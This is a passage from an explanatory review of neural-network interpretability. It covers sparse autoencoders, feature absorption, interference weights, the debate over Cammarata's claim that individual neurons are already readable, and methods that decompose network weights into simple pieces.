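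These alternatives affect what to do about the problem. Elhage and colleagues had proposed training networks without superposition, unmixing the features of ordinary networks afterwards, or combining the two. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at the first approach on language models. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminated superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

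Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a network has a single neuron, either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict A's answer with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three answers for the other inputs. Its average cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two answers, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues were discussing language models, but the calculation also applies to a classifier with four labels and this loss. They concluded that it was better to leave the network unchanged and unmix its activations afterwards.

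### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool they chose was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. In an image classifier, its input $x$ is usually the list of activations of a layer's channels at one position in the picture. An encoder turns this list into a longer one:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

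$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the original layer, and together they form the dictionary. The number $f_i$ is the strength of entry $i$ for this particular input, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants that training also sets. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries, which favours explanations that use few of them. A larger $\lambda$ makes the explanations sparser and the rebuilt activations less accurate. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

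To see the penalty's effect in the pentagon, suppose the dictionary contains the five arrows and the activation to explain is exactly arrow 2. Entry 2 with strength 1 rebuilds it perfectly. So do entries 1 and 3 with strength 1.62 each, because the sum of their arrows points the same way as arrow 2 and is 0.62 times as long. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first solution and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so it favors the first, which is sparser. But when features 1 and 3 really are present together, the solution with the lowest penalty is wrong, because it uses feature 2 alone with strength 0.62. The autoencoder thus relies on features being rare, the same assumption that makes superposition useful. Hundreds of neurons allow many more directions that hardly overlap, so such errors should be less common.

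Nobody knows in advance how many entries a dictionary should have. Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion activations. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096 entries. Some entries stop responding to anything during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the dictionary was rebuilding badly. A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

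The dictionary entries come without labels. To find out what an entry represents, researchers look at pictures that activate it at many different levels, because the strongest examples alone may not show a second meaning. They can also use feature visualization and ablation on an entry, just as on a neuron. If $W$ now stands for the weights between two layers, the connection from direction $d$ in the first layer to direction $e$ in the second is $e^{\top}Wd$. Researchers can then trace circuits as before, with dictionary entries in place of neurons.

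Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods of finding sparse explanations but worried that these could extract features the network itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because it resembles an ordinary network layer. They left open whether the features an autoencoder finds are the network's real building blocks or a convenient description. They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

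### Dictionaries for image networks

Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training autoencoders on five early layers. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as the neurons they covered. One neuron that the original researchers could not classify contributed to several recognizable features, including detectors for gradual changes in brightness in different directions.

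No neuron in the hand-traced family of curve detectors covered certain orientations. Gorton tested the dictionary entries on artificial curves of many orientations and radii and found entries that responded to several of the missing orientations. The autoencoder also mostly separated the responses of a neuron that detects curves in two very different orientations. Two of the neuron's three main entries each responded to one orientation, but the third still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, this entry became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third entry was a fault of the autoencoder and not a real feature.

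Gorton's results also show that InceptionV1's visible divisions are a poor guide to its features. The network's designers divided most of its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton initially assumed that each feature would keep to one branch, but in dictionaries for a whole layer, many features seemed to be spread over several. Even the feature most concentrated on the branch with five-by-five filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton described the work as a very early report that gave examples and did not try to establish the trend systematically.

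*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued with five middle layers. Its dictionaries had 16 entries per neuron and allowed 32 entries in total to be active at once. Some entries in the second of these layers respond to animals facing left or right. They feed an entry for animal faces in the next layer, which feeds entries for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Like the hand-traced dog-head circuit, this one handles the two orientations separately and then combines them. It is also a short, hand-picked example.

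Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of a more recent image network, which classifies aircraft by type. Several entries corresponded to recognizable aircraft parts. Sharma tested some of the entries by blurring the relevant patches of the image and by suppressing the entries themselves, then measured how the score for each aircraft type changed. Some entries were still polysemantic, and many could be located only roughly in the image.

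Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) attempted a broader assessment in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on each of three image networks and three collections of pictures, 27 combinations in all. To score an entry, they divided pictures into a four-by-four grid and had an AI model describe each square in words. A language model used the descriptions and activations from five pictures to guess what the entry detected, then used that guess to predict the entry's activations on ten other pictures, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 would be perfect.

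The autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variation, but their average interpretability scores were much lower, between 0.02 and 0.43. Good rebuilding therefore doesn't guarantee readable entries. Other common measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with this score or with one another, so the ranking of two autoencoders can depend on which measure a researcher picks.

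It is less clear that the low scores show a failure of unmixing. Many of the dictionaries were hardly sparse, and the ordinary autoencoders had about half their entries active at a time. The sparsest kind used less than 1% of its entries at a time and had the highest scores in most of the comparisons. The descriptions also lose visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, so an entry for a particular texture might score badly only because nobody described it. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method against people's judgements and found a correlation of 0.62, but they used only 14 pictures and two entries, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

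### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the first of two faults that follow directly from the way sparse autoencoders balance accuracy against sparsity. A feature with one entry in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, each for a special case. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's dictionary had separate entries for words beginning with a capital L and a small l. A dictionary for an image network might have one entry for fur or many for different kinds of fur. The extra entries let the autoencoder match each special case more closely without using more entries at once.

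Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognize and group. But because of splitting, the number of parts depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Researchers therefore can't use sparse autoencoders to determine how many features a layer has or to single out one level of detail as the right one.

Feature absorption is more serious because it makes an entry's label false. Suppose a classifier represents "dog" and "beagle" as two directions at right angles, and a picture of a beagle contains both features with strength 1. A dictionary with one entry for each direction would need both entries, at a total strength of 2. But the autoencoder can replace the "beagle" entry with one that points halfway between the two directions and represents both features by itself, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The rebuilt activations are just as accurate and the penalty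 on total strength is lower, so training favours this replacement. The entry that appears to detect dogs is then active for most dogs but not for beagles.

Chanin and colleagues showed this in a small model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present.

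Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in working language models. One entry seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not respond to "short", which had its own entry. The "short" entry's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "begins with S" direction as the main entry's was, but the entry was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Removing this component from the "short" entry eliminated the entry's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, but changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Their measure counted only clear cases in which a single entry had taken over, so it probably underestimated the problem.

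These experiments concern language models, but the mechanism requires only that one feature never occurs without another. ImageNet's dog breeds meet this condition, since every picture of a beagle is a picture of a dog. If someone switched off an apparent dog entry in an image classifier and the classifier still recognized beagles, they might wrongly conclude that it does not use a general dog feature for them.

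### Features that vary continuously

Splitting and the missing curve detectors may both arise because some features aren't single directions. A curve can have any orientation $\theta$, which a network could represent with two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, that trace out a circle as the curve turns. A sparse autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it might cover this circle with eight dictionary entries, each for a range of orientations, while a larger dictionary might use sixteen. Because orientation is continuous, there is no correct number of entries.

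Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders often break up continuous features in this way. A manifold here is a curved line or surface along which such a feature varies. Most of their evidence comes from language models, where temperatures, colours and days of the week form smooth shapes in the activations. They argue that breaking up these shapes explains several complaints about autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same shape differently, which would account for some of the disagreement between their dictionaries. Strengthening one entry can push the activations off the shape, which would explain why doing so often fails to change the network's behaviour as intended. An entry that covers an arbitrary stretch of the shape may also have no sensible label.

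Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single entries with blocks of several directions. Their method limits the number of active blocks but lets the numbers inside an active block vary freely, so one block can represent the whole range of orientations. On artificial data made of overlapping circles, spheres and similar shapes, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a top-k autoencoder. This advantage was expected, because the researchers generated the data according to the assumptions behind blocks. The results on DINOv3, a recent image network, are more informative. Blocks described its activations more compactly, and its features typically needed two to four dimensions.

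Fel and colleagues found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from a single continuous curve manifold. If this is right, Gorton filled gaps in a set of samples from that manifold, and the whole family is a better candidate for a crisp subsystem than any one detector. The first claim of *Zoom In* would also be too simple, because a feature can need several directions at once. Features would still need to be unmixed, since blocks of directions can overlap on shared neurons just as single directions can.

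### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary would leave a problem with the connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when features overlap, the weights between them overlap too. The pentagon again provides an example. Its job is to copy each of five features from input to output, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. The actual connections, in order around the pentagon, are

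$$
W^{\top}W =
\begin{pmatrix}
1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\
0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81\\
-0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81\\
-0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31\\
0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

Only the five 1s on the diagonal perform the intended computation. The other 20 entries are interference weights, which arise because five arrows can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. A researcher who had identified all five features correctly would still see every feature connected to every other. The matrix would fail Simon's test for a nearly decomposable system, which requires entries outside the blocks to be small, even though the task separates perfectly into five parts.

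Dropping the small weights doesn't solve the problem. In the pentagon, some interference weights are almost as large as the real ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly also trained a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone doesn't show which weights belong to the algorithm. The long tail of small connections to InceptionV1's curve detectors could contain both real and interference weights.

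A more principled test is to remove one connection at a time and measure how much the loss rises. If it doesn't rise, the connection was not helping. But the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features in each of two layers would require a hundred trillion tests. Olah, Turner and Conerly tried substitutes that need less computation, such as ranking connections by their average effect, and some of these picked out most of the useful connections in the toy models. They describe the note as very preliminary, but they think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole network through its circuits, rather than explaining its answer to one input at a time.

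They would like to set the interference aside and study only the weights that help the network do its job, but they aren't fully convinced this is safe. Interference weights still affect the output. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. An account of a classifier that left out the interference would be easier to understand, but it could miss some of the classifier's mistakes.

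## The view that individual neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate unrelated features that are mixed together in single neurons. Nick Cammarata helped report this mixing in *Zoom In*, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors had misread their evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, now thinks researchers can study most neurons directly, without unmixing them first. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

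Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. He rejects the explanation that a network short of neurons puts unrelated things on the same neuron just because they rarely interfere. A network could do that in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding cats and cars on one neuron. If the network instead groups things for a reason, the grouping could help a researcher understand how it works.

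### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined this neuron. Because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, feature visualization tends to add whiskers and fur even if the neuron mainly responds to something else. The team adjusted the method so that the synthetic image activates the network along the same path as real photographs.

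They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly, which they call its negative pole. ReLU hides this pole in InceptionV1, but the neuron's total input before ReLU still shows it. V-shaped outlines, such as those of a fox's pointed face, flames and a fireboat's jets of water, excited the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

Olah and colleagues relied on feature visualization to rule out a shared property, so their argument fails if the method added the whiskers. But "V shape" is such a loose description that someone looking for a V can find one in most photographs. The foxes, flames and fireboats are better evidence for it than the cats and cars, because we would have no reason to expect them from a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. The neuron's response to cat legs, which the original researchers also reported, fits the new description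 less obviously.

### The car that nothing reads out

The other example was the car detector whose signal the network seemed to store among dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

Suppose four dog neurons each have an activation of 1 for their own breed and 0.5 for any car. A later neuron could recover the car signal by adding the four activations and subtracting 1.5. A car would give 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a single dog would give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The later neuron would detect only cars, as long as dogs appear one at a time.

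Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination in this way. According to 高, the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and ablate its connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, including cars seen from the front. Feature visualization kept producing dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training pictures, which made the neurons look like dog neurons. Their signals then pass to separate circuits for cars and for dogs.

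The missing readout is stronger evidence than the new visualizations because it doesn't depend on interpreting a picture. It removes one example of superposition but doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

### Retraining with a newer design

Better tools don't explain everything, because InceptionV1's later layers really are messy. Researchers had estimated that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were messy again. He blames design problems that overloaded these layers. Engineers have since changed such networks to help deep layers learn, and he thinks readable neurons were an unintended benefit. With these improvements, and the same training data and network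 size, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons "easily interpretable".

高 gives ConvNeXt, an image-network design from 2022, as an example of the newer architectures. It differs from InceptionV1 in several ways. Each of its blocks adds its result to its input,

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + F(x_{\text{in}}),$$

whereas an InceptionV1 layer replaces its input. A late layer in InceptionV1 therefore has to spend some neurons on passing along information that it doesn't otherwise use, which is one way it could run short. ConvNeXt also rescales activations to a standard range and gives each block a hidden layer four times as wide as its input. A comparison of the two designs changes all of this at once, so by itself it can't show which difference made the neurons readable.

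The team judged legibility by inspecting the neurons with the improved visualizations, and Cammarata put the retrained network online so that others can check. Inspection is a weaker test than using a description to predict a neuron's response to new pictures, since people are good at finding a theme in a set of images. Being one step away from naming the object does not by itself make last-layer neurons readable, because the last layer of InceptionV1 was in the same position and was the least readable.

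In the most informative experiment, which varied network size over a 300-fold range, Cammarata found neurons broadly readable at every size. If a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixing, the small networks should have had the least readable neurons. Instead, they had single neurons that covered many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among neurons specialized in particular kinds.

In Bricken and colleagues' example of one neuron and four kinds of input, every pairing lowers the loss equally, so pairing a sedan with a beagle is as good as pairing it with a truck. In a real network, the sedan and the truck are easier to pair because both have wheels and windows, which the same few weights can detect in either vehicle. The features in Elhage and colleagues' simplest toy models have no such shared parts. These models could be correct about unrelated features and still be a poor guide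 to photographs, where most things resemble something else.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", which contains those letters, and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't. To someone who saw the neuron only after training, its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated.

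Cammarata describes a similar case with images. A neuron that at first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round objects and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. He and his colleagues had proposed the idea in a 2021 paper on CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, but he had not yet watched neurons change during training. When he later retrained InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, they were starting to respond to related things.

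This would make a neuron's history easier to understand, but not necessarily the neuron itself. Enough small steps can connect almost any two things, so a sensible route may link rapeseed and broccoli even though nobody could guess the second from the first. A neuron like this may have no short description that is accurate for every input, and having one is among the conditions for a crisp subsystem. 高 explains that "clean" in the essay means that the network has a coherent organization people can read, not that each neuron has only one job.

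### Telling a shared pattern from an arbitrary mixture

Experiments on the cat-and-car neuron could distinguish the two explanations without relying on anyone's impression of a visualization:

| Test | If the neuron detects a V shape | If it mixes cats and cars arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|
| Show V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars | It responds | It mostly doesn't respond |
| Round off a cat's face but keep the fur and whiskers | The response falls | The response remains |
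| Ablate the inputs that detect fur and eyes | It still responds to cats and cars | It still responds to cars but not to cats |
| Retrain the network several times | Cats and car fronts often share a neuron again | Cats share a neuron with different things each time |

The foxes and flames are evidence of the first kind. The ablation test is more decisive because it shows whether the two responses have a common cause.

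A neuron produced by recursive generalization would look like an arbitrary mixture in the ablation test, because removing the input for the letters "iy" could leave the response to "do it yourself" intact. But its responses should be related, unlike those in an arbitrary mixture. To check this without relying on hindsight, researchers could show judges one of a neuron's responses and ask them to pick out another from a list that also contains other neurons' responses. If the mixtures are arbitrary, the judges should do no better than chance. Researchers could also watch the neuron during training, when each new response should be closely related to an existing one.

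### The audit of a language model

Cammarata extends the claim to language models, where earlier results were discouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. That year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

His new estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. Such a model's neurons work differently from those in InceptionV1. Each takes two weighted sums of its inputs, $g$ and $u$, and outputs

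$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The first sum works as a gate. If $g = 4$, the activation is 7.9 when $u = 2$ and −7.9 when $u = -2$. If $g = -4$, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.14 for either value of $u$. A neuron can therefore do one job with large positive activations and another with large negative ones.

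Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

The figures depend on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores an activation. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats. Counting weak responses increases the number of subjects each neuron responds to, though Cammarata says the additional subjects are usually related to the main one. When he closely examined strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

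Auditors can also define "strong" differently. If a neuron's largest activation is 10, one auditor might count everything above 5, which could include one word in ten thousand. Another might count the top 1% of activations, which could include values as low as 1 and many more kinds of text. Cammarata would rather not impose one rule on all neurons, and warns against treating any single score as precise. The tools also make mistakes. One attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

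Weak activations can hide real mixing, as they did in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how much weak activations matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

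Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. These tests provide stronger evidence than inspection by eye, but random text is an easy comparison, and both the repair test and the ablation favour strong activations. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

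Other researchers had already begun studying individual neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. Many of the features they learned were copies of individual neurons, but transcoders also represented many interpretable concepts that had no dedicated neuron.

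Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, and not just at what activates them. One neuron is active for questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, which would complicate its description.

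### Replies to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes several sceptical replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

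Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of neurons involved makes this a practical problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons had to stay active in each of 23 open models to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the rise in the companion paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons to explain rose about twentyfold, from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The paper also points out that the companion paper's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons its model keeps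 leaves out a group that is always on. Including that group raises the share to about 18%. These measurements don't test whether the neurons have readable functions.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but asks whether it serves the field's original purpose, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. The same question applies to an image classifier. A description based on ordinary photographs may be accurate for nearly all of them and fail on the unusual picture that causes a serious mistake.

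### Compression between the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position about transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer's layers share a list of numbers called the residual stream. The neurons are in separate blocks, called MLPs, that read from the stream and add their results back to it. Linsefors thinks that features overlap in the stream but not on the neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained networks that use nearly all their capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

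One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the stream has 768 numbers for each token, while the 12 layers have 36,864 neurons in total, all of which write to it. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap.

Another reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ features are present with strength 1, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.26 for $k = 50$ and $d = 768$. With a detection threshold of 0.5, about 2.5% of absent features would be detected by mistake. If overlapping neurons added the same amount of noise again, the typical error would rise to 0.36 and the false detection rate to about 8%. A model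 with thousands of possible features would then make hundreds of false detections at a time. Linsefors doubts that correcting these errors would benefit a network enough to be worthwhile.

She also cites a method that splits a network's weights into simple pieces. It finds fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one might expect more if each neuron served several unrelated computations. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the method finds all the pieces.

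Individual neurons could be readable even though language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, because a fact doesn't need its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. A model could recall a basketball player's sport by combining neurons for athletes, a team and a city, and use each of them for many other facts. The number of possible combinations is far larger than the number of neurons.

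Toy models leave the question open. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues shows that overlapping computation is possible. Another network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but that example is now in doubt. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) agree with Linsefors that the narrow stream forces connections to overlap, but they still describe neurons as polysemantic. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks MLPs are already fairly tractable but expects the stream to need a method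 that finds groups of directions.

Linsefors's distinction might also explain the difference between the two image-network designs. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so the neurons that compute also carry all the information to the next layer, and any compression has to happen in them. Like a transformer, a ConvNeXt has a narrow residual stream and wider hidden layers. If the distinction carries over, its stream channels should be harder to read than the hidden neurons in the same block. Olah and colleagues could then be right about some of the mixing in InceptionV1, and Cammarata could be right that neurons in newer networks are mostly readable.

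## The view that the parts are to be found in the weights

Linsefors based part of her case about neurons on a method she helped develop, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that the weights are the right thing to divide because they carry out the computation, while activations are only its results. In InceptionV1, for example, activations can show that a picture contains wheels and windows, and the weights make a car detector by adding the two together.

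Proponents of this view also object to how other methods rebuild a network. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a different architecture from the layers they explain, so they can learn structure of their own, such as feature splitting. Pieces of the weights stay within the original architecture, because any combination of them is a set of weights the same network could have had.

### Splitting a weight matrix

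The newer methods write the matrix $W$ of weights between two layers as a sum:

$$W = u_1v_1^{\top} + u_2v_2^{\top} + \dots + u_Cv_C^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is. It measures how much of the pattern $v$ the input contains, by taking their dot product, and adds that much of the pattern $u$ to the output. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

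If the input is (1, 1), the first piece reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes (4, 2). The second reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing, because the input is at right angles to its $v$. Deleting or halving the second piece therefore leaves the output at (4, 2). For the input (1, −1), the first piece writes nothing and the second writes (2, 6). Both pieces contribute to all four weights, so we couldn't find them by sorting individual weights into groups.

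The same matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways. One is by neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each piece now holds the incoming weights of one output neuron, and both are active for the input (1, 1). If the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the earlier split needs one piece to account for each input, while the split by neuron needs two. In these terms, Cammarata thinks the split by neuron is already good.

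Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for a good split:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. Any one input needs as few pieces as possible.
3. Removing the pieces an input doesn't need, in any combination and wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out pieces that merely form a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for every training picture, each designed to produce the network's answer for that picture, and adds a last piece to make the total come out right. Switching on only the current picture's piece gives a perfect output, but the pieces reveal nothing about how the network works. They fail the third requirement because switching some of the other pictures' pieces back on would spoil the answer.

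None of the four requirements mentions a description that people can understand. Whether the pieces have one is something to check afterwards.

### From attributions to random ablations

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network, so it could span several layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers. Removing the component that stores this fact should affect the network's output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

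For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the components with the largest estimates, runs the input through the resulting network and adjusts the components so that the output matches the original network's output. Penalties also keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and keep each component simple.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they knew what the components should be. One was the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The natural way to split its pentagon is to treat each feature's arrow as a piece, which gives five pieces for a matrix with only two rows. The approach accommodates superposition by allowing more pieces than rows.

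When one feature in the pentagon is present, its piece alone reproduces the network's output, whether the other four are on, off or anywhere between. But when two non-neighbouring features are present, the network falsely detects the absent feature between them, and we need that feature's piece as well to reproduce the error. A split that meets the requirements therefore has to include the mistakes that interference causes.

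The method found the expected components in all three test networks, with small errors. One test network was the one that appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. That example is now in doubt, so the method's success on it is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the earlier method, which was impractical because every component took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and the method relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. The new method confines each component to one matrix and makes it rank-one. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has 2,359,296 weights, but a rank-one component of it takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

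This version recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier test networks and in two harder ones on which its predecessor had failed. But it now splits a mechanism that runs through several layers into separate pieces, which researchers have to regroup.

### Learning which pieces matter

The stochastic method replaces gradient estimates with a second network that predicts how important each piece is for a given input. The prediction $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. The training program then sets the strength of the piece to

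$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always keeps its full strength. With $g = 0.4$ the strength falls somewhere between 0.4 and 1, and with $g = 0$ it can be anything from 0 to 1. The program runs the input through the network with these strengths and compares the output with the original.

A penalty on the total importance pushes every predicted importance $g$ towards 0, and errors in the output push some of them back up. Suppose a piece contributes 2 to the score for "dog" and its $g$ is 0. Its strength then averages one half, so the score is too low by 1 on average, and raising $g$ reduces the error. If a piece is idle, its strength doesn't affect the output, so only the penalty acts and $g$ falls to 0. Training adjusts the pieces at the same time, which favours splits in which more pieces are idle.

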